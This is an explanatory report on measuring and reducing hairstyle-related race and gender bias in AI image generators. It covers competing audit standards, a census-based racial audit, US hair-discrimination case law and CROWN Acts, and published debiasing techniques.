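Many audits compare generated portraits with the real population. By this standard, if 85% of people with buzz cuts are men, about 85% of the portraits generated for "a person with a buzz cut" should show men. The best argument for this standard is that people learn from pictures. In AlDahoul and colleagues' survey experiment, six portraits of bearded men raised viewers' estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards. Real proportions also give auditors a standard that developers can't change by choosing different training data. But someone has to choose which population to use, and the proportions for afros would differ between the United States, Nigeria and the whole world. Real proportions can also reflect past discrimination. If employers have pushed Black women to straighten their hair, fewer of them wear afros, and a generator that matches the population will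 reproduce that effect.

A less demanding standard is that a generator shouldn't exaggerate its training data. This separates what the model added from what was already in the data, and it helps identify causes that a developer can fix, such as strong guidance. However, a model that faithfully reproduces a lopsided dataset meets the standard. The result also depends on which captions an auditor counts, as Seshadri and colleagues found for occupations. Outsiders can't apply the standard to a closed generator.

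Another standard is that pictures should vary in whatever the prompt leaves open. A user who types "person" hasn't chosen a gender, and four pictures of men don't offer a choice of one. Anyone can check for variety without knowing who wears buzz cuts in real life or what the training pictures showed. But the standard doesn't specify how much variety is enough, and an even split between men and women in pictures of bearded people would give a false impression of who has a beard.

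Under a standard based on harm, a generator shouldn't make things worse for people who are already penalized for their hair. The same statistical skew may therefore matter much more for locs than for blond hair. WHYY's *Pa. legislators and activists celebrate signing of CROWN Act* cites a report that Black women are 2.5 times as likely as other women to have their hair perceived as unprofessional. In a 2023 study described by New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), more than 20% of Black women aged 25 to 34 said that an employer had sent them home because of their hair. A coalition campaigning for laws against hair discrimination commissioned that study, so the figure should be treated with some caution. This standard is hard to apply mainly because counting faces can't measure harm, which depends on how the people look and where the pictures appear.

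### The standards applied to three prompts

A hypothetical generator makes 100 portraits for each of three prompts. For "bald with a beard" it draws 100 men of various races, and for "curly afro" it draws 100 Black people, half of them women. For "buzz cut" it draws 100 men, 40 of them Black. A skew toward Black men for "buzz cut" would fit the SCALEX result that placed a buzz-cut caption about as close to "African" as dreadlocks.

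| Standard | Bald with a beard: all men | Curly afro: all Black | Buzz cut: all men, 40% Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the US population | Passes, or very nearly | Fails, perhaps narrowly | Fails on gender, probably on race |
| Don't exaggerate the training data | Passes on gender | Unknown without a caption count | Unknown without a caption count |
| Vary what the prompt leaves open | Fails on gender if taken literally | Fails on race | Fails on gender, passes on race |
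| Avoid harm to people already penalized | Little obvious harm | Depends on how the people look | Depends on the setting |

Depicting bald, bearded people as men counts as bias only under the variety standard. More than 99% of the bald people and of those with goatees in CelebA are men, so a generator can hardly exaggerate the association. Few users would want half of the pictures to show bearded women. A sensible variety standard would therefore require pictures to include only the kinds of people who have the feature reasonably often, but even this version requires some knowledge of the population. A better test for this style is whether the prompt "a bald woman with a beard" produces a woman, since women with facial hair or hair loss have few other ways to get a picture of someone like themselves.

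For the afro, the variety and harm standards can conflict. A developer could satisfy the variety standard by making half of the people with afros White. If the generator seldom drew Black people for other prompts, this would reduce their share of the portraits for one of the few prompts where they reliably appear.

The buzz cut is the most suspicious of the three because it doesn't depend on hair texture. Black people make up about 14% of the US population, so a 40% share would be accurate only if Black men were about four times as likely as other men to have a buzz cut, which nobody seems to have measured. A generator could also meet the training-data standard but fail the population standard, for instance if its training pictures of short-haired Black men came mostly from sports photography. Showing a Black man by default when asked for a buzz cut could do harm in illustrations for crime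 stories, though it is unobjectionable in a barber's advertisement.

### Is the generator simply informed?

A developer could argue that a model which draws Black people for "afro" has learned an accurate association. The style needs textured hair, most of its wearers are Black, and a user who asks for one probably expects a Black person. A White person with a smooth, rounded perm might look to that user like a mistake or a joke. On this view, removing the association would make the generator less accurate to improve a bias statistic.

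This is a good reason for a generator to show a hairstyle mostly on one group, but not to show it only on that group. Suppose that 90% of people with afros are Black. If someone had to guess the race of one unseen person with an afro, Black would be the best guess. But a generator that follows the same rule for 1,000 portraits will show only Black people, while a representative set would include about 100 people who aren't Black.

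Some people don't fit the association between hair and a group. A woman with light skin and tightly coiled hair, for example, may want a portrait that resembles her. High average accuracy doesn't help her if the generator gets people like her wrong every time.

A generator could match the real racial proportions of people with afros exactly and still stereotype them, for example by showing everyone in 1970s clothes or holding a microphone. Desai and colleagues' example of a person with dreadlocks labelled a musician shows why an audit of "afro" should record clothing, age and setting as well as race.

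### The Virginia audit

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Virginia, is the most thorough recent comparison of generated people with a real population. It tested prompts that mention a surname, a place or an occupation but no race. It didn't test hair, but its method shows what a hair audit would need.

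The prompts took the form "A person with the last name Chen", "A person from Baltimore" or "A person who works as a…", followed by instructions for a plain, ID-style photograph. The researchers chose 50 surnames, 50 places and 50 occupations and generated 100 pictures for each with each of three models, Imagen 4 Fast, Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, for a total of 15,000 pictures per model. All three are cheaper, faster versions of their makers' generators, so better versions may behave differently.

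Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the people into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other. The researchers then compared the result for each prompt with US Census Bureau data, using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of pictures in racial category *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is that category's share in the census data. If a city is 60% White, 30% Black and 10% Asian, and the pictures are 80% White, 10% Black and 10% Asian, the distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) = 0.20. This means 20 of 100 pictures would need to show someone of another race to match the city. For a racial mix like that of the whole United States, a generator with the right probabilities would still average a distance of about 0.06 on 100 pictures by chance.

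| | Imagen 4 Fast | Flux Schnell | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance, all prompts | 0.312 | 0.310 | 0.452 |
| Places | 0.325 | 0.299 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.313 | 0.330 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.523 |
| Average skin lightness of people classified as Black (0–100) | 50.1 | 48.0 | 31.5 |

All three models drew too few Black people relative to the census. Imagen fell short on every prompt for which the census share was above 5%, and the gaps were largest for surnames and places where that share was above 40%, such as Charles and Baltimore. Imagen and Flux drew too many White people, while Stable Diffusion drew too few. The models did best on names tied closely to one national origin. "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim" had distances below 0.1 in every model.

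The researchers picked the names, places and jobs most common in each racial group, so these averages describe those prompts rather than typical use. The averages also depend on Gemini's labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two members of the team who labeled 300 pictures agreed with each other at 0.786 and with Gemini at 0.715 on average. For the Hispanic category, agreement was only 0.463. Gemini often labeled people Hispanic when the human raters considered them White, so the figures for those two groups are the least reliable.

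The models ranked differently on skin tone. Stable Diffusion's pictures were furthest from the census but had the darkest and most varied skin tones. Imagen's skin tones were the lightest and most uniform, partly because it drew so few Black people. Gemini classified only 172 of Imagen's pictures as Black, about 1% if that count covers all 15,000.

The researchers also measured sameness:

homogeneity gap = average similarity within a group − average similarity to other groups

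In all three models, pictures classified as Black were more alike than those of other racial groups, with a gap of 0.110 in Flux. Imagen's darkest faces had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for the next band of skin tones, though the darkest band contained only 40 faces. A generator could draw the right number of Black people and still make them look too much alike. Hair may account for some of the resemblance, since it influences face-recognition scores, but the audit didn't record it.

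Mucher and colleagues don't recommend that image generators aim to match the census. They note that 5% of US lawyers are Black and ask whether a generator should reproduce that share or show a more equal future. The pictures of software developers came fairly close to the census, which meant they showed few Black or Hispanic people. They suggest that one school district might want pictures that match its own population, while another might prefer pictures that include more people from underrepresented groups.

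The researchers prefer measurement to targets partly for legal reasons. The US Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and a public body that required an AI company's images to show a particular racial mix might be compelling speech. The researchers argue that factual measurements of a model's output are legally safer because they don't force the company to express an opinion. They also distinguish classifying pictures to look for bias from classifying people by race to hand out benefits, which the Constitution restricts. Courts already accept investigative testing in housing and employment cases.

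The choice of prompts follows the same reasoning. Bias against "ethnic" names can be evidence of national-origin discrimination in employment, and refusing mortgages in certain neighbourhoods can be evidence of racial discrimination in lending. The argument is plausible, but it relies on an analogy between how people are treated and the pictures a generator produces.

### What a hair benchmark would need

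The audit could score "Chen" because the Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of surnames. The Bureau doesn't collect data on hairstyles, so there is no equivalent figure for "a person with a curly afro".

A survey could measure what share of each group wears a given hairstyle. It would need a representative sample of adults who report their gender, race and age and pick their current hairstyle from photographs. Photographs are necessary because words are too vague. For example, two research teams looked at portraits of the same members of parliament and reached very different counts of women with "short hair". Researchers could then use Bayes' rule to combine the survey results with census figures and calculate each group's share of the people who wear a style.

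Rare combinations would be the hard part. Suppose that 10% of Black adults and 0.2% of other adults have afros, and that Black adults are 13% of the population. The Black share of people with afros is then

0.10 × 0.13 / (0.10 × 0.13 + 0.002 × 0.87) = 0.88

A survey of 5,000 adults who aren't Black would include about ten with afros. By chance, it could easily include as few as four or as many as 17, which would put the benchmark, the share of people with afros who are Black, anywhere between 95% and 81%. An auditor could not use it to decide whether a generator that drew Black people in 92% of its afro portraits was exaggerating the association. Buzz cuts are easier to benchmark because more people have them. If 15% of men and 1% of women had one, a sample of 5,000 women would include about 50, and men's share of buzz cuts would be uncertain by only about two points either way.

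Researchers could label street photographs or school yearbooks more cheaply, but raters who use hair to judge race would build the association between the two into the benchmark. Any figures would also need to be updated regularly and specify the country they cover. In the Virginia audit, Stable Diffusion generated so many Asian faces that its output was far from US data, though the researchers point out that it was closer to the makeup of the world's population.

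Until such data exist, an auditor can still measure variety and compare generators. If a model is open and its training data is public, the auditor can also test whether it exaggerates patterns in that training data. But no figure yet supports a claim that a generator draws "too many" Black people with afros.

### Hairstyle and race in US law

American courts have long argued over whether a rule about hair can be a rule about race. In *Rogers v. American Airlines, Inc.* (1981), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York considered a Black airport agent's challenge to the airline's ban on all-braided hairstyles for employees in jobs like hers. The agent, who wore cornrows, argued that the style was part of the cultural and historical essence of Black American women.

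The court rejected her challenge to the rule itself. It reasoned that a ban on afros might be unlawful because an afro is natural, but that braids are the product of "artifice" and an "easily changed characteristic". It also noted that the rule applied to everyone, that she hadn't alleged that mostly Black people wore the style, and that she first wore it to work soon after a White actress had made it popular in the film *10*. The airline had let her cover her hair with a hairpiece, and when she complained that this caused severe headaches, the judge suggested a larger one. The court let her proceed only with her claim that the airline had enforced the rule unevenly.

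The same disagreement arose in the Eleventh Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2017). In 2010 a company in Mobile, Alabama, offered Chastity Jones, a Black woman, a job answering customers' calls. It withdrew the offer when she refused to cut off her dreadlocks. A manager told her that dreadlocks "tend to get messy", but said she didn't mean Jones's. The federal employment commission sued under Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

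In 2016 a panel of the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. Courthouse News quotes Judge Adalberto Jordan as writing that Title VII bans discrimination over Black hair texture, which a person can't change, but not over a Black hairstyle, which is a choice. In 2017 the full court declined to rehear the case. Jordan defended the distinction by arguing that someone can mask an afro for a while, but the hair will return to its natural state.

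Judge Beverly Martin, dissenting with two colleagues, called the line between the two styles "nonsense". People can restyle an afro too, and the plaintiff in the 1976 case that protected an afro had worn her hair differently for years. Martin relied on *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), in which the Supreme Court treated an employer's demands about how a woman talked, dressed and styled her hair as evidence of sex discrimination. In Martin's view, if hair marks a woman as Black and an employer rejects her because of it, her race probably played a part, even if she could change her hair.

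Her reasoning applies to image generators better than Jordan's does. A generated person has no natural hair to return to, but the words "locs" and "cornrows" can still indicate race in a prompt.

The missing hair benchmark affects these cases too. The *Rogers* court asked whether cornrows were worn mostly by Black people, but a ban can affect Black women at a much higher rate even if most wearers aren't Black. Suppose White women outnumber Black women five to one, and 4% of Black women and 1% of White women wear cornrows. Most women with cornrows are then White, yet a ban affects Black women at four times the rate of White women. Jordan acknowledged that a difference in rates could support a claim of disparate impact, which concerns a neutral rule's unequal effects, but the commission had claimed intentional discrimination.

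State legislatures have since taken up the question through the CROWN Acts (Creating a Respectful and Open World for Natural Hair). California's, passed in 2019, was the first. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Banning Hair Discrimination Emerges as Racial Justice Issue* (2021), it extended the state's definition of race to "traits historically associated with race", including hair texture and styles such as braids, locs and twists. Under that definition, a worker with cornrows doesn't have to prove that she can't change them.

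Thirty states now have some version of the CROWN Act, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Thirty states have passed a version of the CROWN Act*. Legislatures passed 28 of these, and the governors of Arizona and Kentucky issued narrower executive orders. Counts differ depending on whether they include those orders. National Law Review, for example, called Pennsylvania the twenty-eighth state when its governor signed a law in November 2025. Some lists also omit Rhode Island, whose law took effect that July, according to the Rhode Island Legislature's *Rhode Island adds protective hairstyles to racial discrimination law* (2025). Missouri's version covers only education, and Congress has not passed a federal one.

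These laws govern how employers, schools and landlords treat people. They don't regulate generated pictures themselves, so a generator doesn't break them by drawing only Black people for "afro". An employer who used an AI tool to reject job applicants with locs could break them, because the tool would then affect how the employer treats real people.

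## Attempts to weaken the association

Developers can try to weaken the link between hair and a group by changing the prompt, the training pictures, the selection of finished pictures, or the activations inside the generator. No published method of these kinds appears to have been tested on a broad set of hairstyle descriptors. Most tests use occupations. The few hair tests cover blond hair, red hair, beards and afros, and they involve classifiers, face-recognition systems or face generators that don't take written prompts. The only exception is a single prompt for green hair and glasses, tested by AlDahoul and colleagues.

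### Asking for diversity

The easiest intervention is to add an instruction to the prompt. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared plain prompts such as "A CEO in an office" with versions that asked for diversity. It tested both on five models for five occupations, with ten pictures per prompt and about 500 in total. At least two people labelled each picture. The race percentages count only pictured people labelled Asian, Black or White.

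| Pictures of CEOs | Asian/Black/White, plain prompt | Asian/Black/White, diversity prompt | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 80/10/10% | 40/20/40% | 70% | 100% |
| Imagen 4 | 0/0/100% | 89/11/0% | 50% | 90% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0/0/100% | 20/20/60% | 56% | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0/0/100% | 50/50/0% | 0% | 60% |
| Grok-2 Image | 10/0/90% | 50/20/30% | 0% | 100% |

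The instruction often replaced one skew with another. Imagen's CEOs went from all White to none White, and Grok's went from all men to all women. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses changed from all White to all Black, and its teachers from all White to all Asian. With ten pictures per prompt, a shift of 20 percentage points could easily be chance, but a complete reversal is less likely to be, because a generator that drew men and women equally often would produce ten people of the same gender in only about one of every 500 sets.

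One likely reason for the overcorrection is that a picture of one person can't be diverse. The model can follow the instruction only by showing someone other than its usual CEO, and if it makes the same substitution every time, that becomes its new default. A program that picks a gender at random before each picture would avoid this. For "a person with a buzz cut", it could change "person" to "woman" in half of the prompts. Nobody seems to have tested this proposal on a range of hair words.

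### Automatic rewriting

A language model can also add the missing details. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested this on job prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 14 of which had leaned towards one gender. After Claude rewrote the prompts, every one produced at least one person of the less common gender. One prompt still produced none with ChatGPT, two with Mistral and seven with Llama. The better rewriters specified visible features instead of just adding the word "diverse".

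Using a language model to rewrite prompts works only if the model predicts the bias. When models didn't predict that a job would produce mostly women, they varied age, ethnicity or emotion instead of gender. A model can probably identify the association between buzz cuts and men, but it is less likely to correct one that few people have noticed, such as the possible association between buzz cuts and African faces in SCALEX.

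Rewriting prompts can also introduce stereotypes. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of people from 206 countries doing everyday activities and collected the rewritten prompts, which often specified gender, race and age. A request for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home became one for a Middle Eastern couple "wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire". The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts for pictures that showed traditional dress, and in 16.6% of the others.

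The country's name could have led to both the word "traditional" in the rewritten prompts and the traditional dress in the pictures, so the word may not have caused the dress. Alsudais also found traditional dress in about a quarter of the pictures from Google's Nano Banana Pro, whose rewritten prompts, if any, were not available. Deleting "traditional" from the rewritten prompts and running them again would separate the two explanations. The same test would work for a rewriter that adds a gender to a prompt about hair.

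Diversity instructions can also override facts that a prompt implies. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested them on historical events whose participants are known. In the gender test, the instruction increased diversity in 38.6% of cases, and about two-thirds of those pictures also became less accurate. None of these studies measured how often a rewriter changes a hairstyle or group that the user has stated. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examines the standing instructions that developers give these language models. It also used prompts that name occupations, with or without a group word such as "Black".

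### Generating the missing combinations

Developers can instead add rare combinations to the training data. Yazdan Parast and colleagues did this for the blond-hair classifier, which had learned to rely on gender because CelebA contains so few blond men. Their method, diffusion-driven balancing, has four steps:

1. Stable Diffusion 2 learns a new word for a hair colour from 20 to 40 example pictures.
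2. A segmentation program marks the hair in an existing photograph, and Stable Diffusion redraws only that area in the new colour.
3. A filter discards the result unless the original classifier becomes less confident in the old label and the redrawn hair contributes enough to the new one.
4. The researchers retrain the classifier on the original photographs and the new ones.

The added pictures include people with short, straight blond hair, a rare combination in CelebA. The classifier's accuracy on its worst-performing group rose from 42.2% to 85.8%, compared with 81.7% without the filter.

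Average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 87.3%, so the retrained classifier made about three times as many errors. Blond men are less than 1% of the test pictures, so even a gain of more than 40 points for them adds only about 0.4 points to the average. The classifier must have become worse on some other groups.

The method sometimes failed because the segmentation program marked the face along with the hair, and Stable Diffusion redrew both. The model had learned its word for hair that isn't blond from pictures of women, so the word produced a woman's face as well as new hair. The researchers had deliberately chosen pictures of women to make such mistakes less damaging.

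Diffusion-driven balancing improved a classifier, but using its pictures to retrain a text-to-image generator has not been tested. Retraining would require many more combinations, since twenty hairstyles, two genders and six racial groups make 240. A generator would also have to draw them all correctly, and generators already confuse styles such as butterfly locs with others.

### Balancing beards

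Training on equal numbers of images with each hairstyle doesn't guarantee equal results. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, tested this for face recognition. They found 5,000 men with at least 12 clean-shaven photographs and 12 with facial hair, then built training sets with the same men but different proportions of photographs showing facial hair. Each set also included the same 60,000 pictures of women.

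They measured how well a trained network separated pairs of pictures of the same man from pairs of different men:

d′ = (average similarity, same man − average similarity, different men) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of similarity scores. A higher d′ means better recognition.

| Test pair | Black men, clean-shaven training | Black men, balanced training | White men, clean-shaven training | White men, balanced training |
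|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean-shaven | 5.17 | 5.18 | 5.35 | 5.34 |
| One with facial hair | 5.29 | 5.36 | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Both with facial hair | 5.75 | 6.00 | 5.36 | 5.65 |

Balanced training improved recognition of men with facial hair, but the gap between the easiest and hardest pairs grew from 0.58 to 0.82 for Black men and hardly changed for White men. Recognition was better for White men when they were clean-shaven in both pictures and better for Black men otherwise, so the share of bearded men in a test set can change which race seems to be at a disadvantage.

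Balancing the training data might work better for a generator's defaults, because the proportions in its output tend to follow those in its captions. But a generator trained on equal numbers of men and women with buzz cuts could still draw one group less convincingly than the other.

### Filtering the output

An older method corrects the mix of men and women after generation. Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation*, trained a generative adversarial network on CelebA to produce faces labelled blond or not blond. Men made up 3.97% of the blond faces it generated, compared with 5.72% in the training data, so the network amplified the imbalance.

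They first retrained the network with more weight on the rare combinations, then filtered its output by rejection sampling:

chance of keeping a picture ∝ target share of its group / current share of its group

If 3.97% of the blond people pictured are men, an ideal filter would produce an even split by keeping every man and about 4% of the women. It would need nearly 13 pictures for each one it kept. Retraining raised the men's share to 18.23%, which would reduce that number to fewer than three. After both retraining and filtering, a classifier labelled 47.11% of the blond people as men. It labelled 47.15% as men in a reference set that was exactly half men, so the method essentially reached its target.

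This is direct evidence that developers can weaken an association between hair and gender, though only for one hair colour in a model that took labels instead of sentences. The same filter would work on pictures of "a person with a buzz cut", but it would depend on a gender classifier. If the classifier mistook many women with buzz cuts for men, the filter would discard them and keep mostly women with makeup or earrings. The numbers of men and women would look balanced, but women who don't fit the stereotype would still be missing.

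### Subtracting a gender direction

Filtering discards pictures, so many recent methods instead steer the generator as it makes each picture. In *Latent Directions* (2024), adding a learned "woman" direction to a prompt for a doctor in Stable Diffusion XL raised the share of women from 0% to 52% of 100 pictures. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that steers the process away from the region associated with a biased concept. The method was tested on pictures of nurses, firefighters and CEOs.

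Hair poses a particular problem for steering, because the direction from "woman" to "man" inside a model may include a haircut. In a toy model with two numbers, the first measures how masculine a face looks and the second how short the hair is. If the men in the model's portraits usually have shorter hair, the gender direction might be (0.8, 0.6). Suppose "a person with a buzz cut" sits at (1, 1). Making the face neutral means subtracting 1.25 times the direction:

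(1, 1) − 1.25 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0, 0.25)

The face is now neutral, but the hair has lost three-quarters of its shortness, so a user who asked for a buzz cut might get a bob.

Measurements inside Stable Diffusion suggest that balancing gender could also change hair. In SCALEX, Zeng and colleagues found that hair captions line up along the difference between "man" and "woman". Shi and colleagues report that their method of balancing gender preserves facial expressions, glasses, background and race, but they don't list hair.

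A possible remedy is to measure the gender direction with the hairstyle held constant, by comparing "a man with a buzz cut" with "a woman with a buzz cut". In the toy model, the hair part would cancel, leaving (0.8, 0) as the gender direction. The same subtraction would then give (0, 1), a neutral face with the buzz cut intact. This method has apparently not been tried on a range of hairstyles.

In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) show that earlier methods had the side effect of changing a man's house when they changed his race, and they propose a method that leaves the house unchanged. A house is clearly separate from race, but it is less clear whether a method that changes a person's apparent race should keep the original hair texture or change it too.

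d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, published a more flexible method in October 2026. The user describes each option in a sentence, such as "a photo of a young person". A model trained on pictures and text converts the sentences into directions, and a small add-on network estimates from the generator's inner layers where each unfinished picture lies along them. For nine pictures and three age groups, the program assigns three pictures to each group, matching each picture as far as possible to the group it already resembles. It then steers each one towards its group and repeats the assignment at every step.

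On occupation prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, d'Audiffret and colleagues' steering method reduced the distance from an even racial split from 0.558 to 0.195, compared with 0.401 for Shi and colleagues' method. It did worse on gender, scoring 0.200 against 0.046 for Shi and colleagues' method. Because the method needs no labelled pictures, someone could apply it to locs or Bantu knots, which CelebA doesn't label. d'Audiffret and colleagues give one hair example, in which they steer six faces towards red hair in a generator that doesn't use text prompts. They also warn that steering one feature can change others. When they balanced eyeglasses on CelebA, the gender balance changed too.

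*FairStyle* (2022) comes closest to testing a named Black hairstyle. It adjusted StyleGAN2, an older face generator, with respect to "a person with afro hairstyle" and shows the same faces before and after. The adjustment changes how often afros appear but does not change the race of the people who have them.

### Extra details can bring the bias back

A correction that works on short prompts may fail on longer ones. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* tested two debiased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one with a retrained text encoder and one using Shi and colleagues' method. With simple occupation prompts, men made up 49% of the people generated by the first version and 31% by the second. With detailed prompts that didn't mention gender but were selected to produce men, the shares rose to 76% and 67%.

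These prompts are deliberately difficult, so typical users would see smaller shifts. Still, a hairstyle is the kind of detail that could undo a correction. One prompt the search found for producing female engineers breaks off after "short, messy, honey-b", apparently partway through a description of honey-blonde hair. The researchers did not test hair words systematically.

### Box braids under an equal-race rule

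Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures of "a person with box braids" and 90 of the people are Black. The other ten are split equally among five other groups, including Latino people. The generator draws the braids correctly on 80% of the Black people but only 40% of the others, because its training data included few of them with box braids. A developer could require equal shares for all six groups or, more mildly, require that a quarter of the people not be Black. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that neither rule changes how well the generator draws braids.

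| | No rule | A quarter not Black | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people in 100 pictures | 90 | 75 | 17 |
| Correct box braids in 100 pictures | 76 | 70 | 47 |
| Chance that four pictures include a Black person with correct braids | 99% | 97% | 44% |
| Chance that four pictures include a Latino person with correct braids | 3% | 8% | 24% |

Equal shares produce the most variety, which helps a Latina user who wants a portrait that looks like her. But more than half of the pictures now show the wrong hairstyle, and a Black user who typed the same prompt expecting to see someone like herself will usually have to try again.

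Better training could fix the accuracy problem. If the generator drew box braids correctly on 80% of people in every group, equal shares would no longer reduce the number of correct braids. The Black user's chance would still be 44%, however, because the rule doesn't use "box braids" as evidence of whom she wants to see. Both users could name a group in the prompt, and a rule should never override that. Without better training, though, naming a group would give the Black user correct braids 80% of the time and the Latino user only 40%.

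The best rule depends on the developer's standard and the picture's purpose. A salon that specializes in Black hair and a textbook on world hairstyles could send the same prompt but need pictures of different people. A developer could also choose which features to vary for each hairstyle. For box braids, the program could vary gender and age but change the racial mix only slightly. For a buzz cut, which works on any hair texture, it could vary race as well. This would preserve more of what the hair words imply, but it is also untested.
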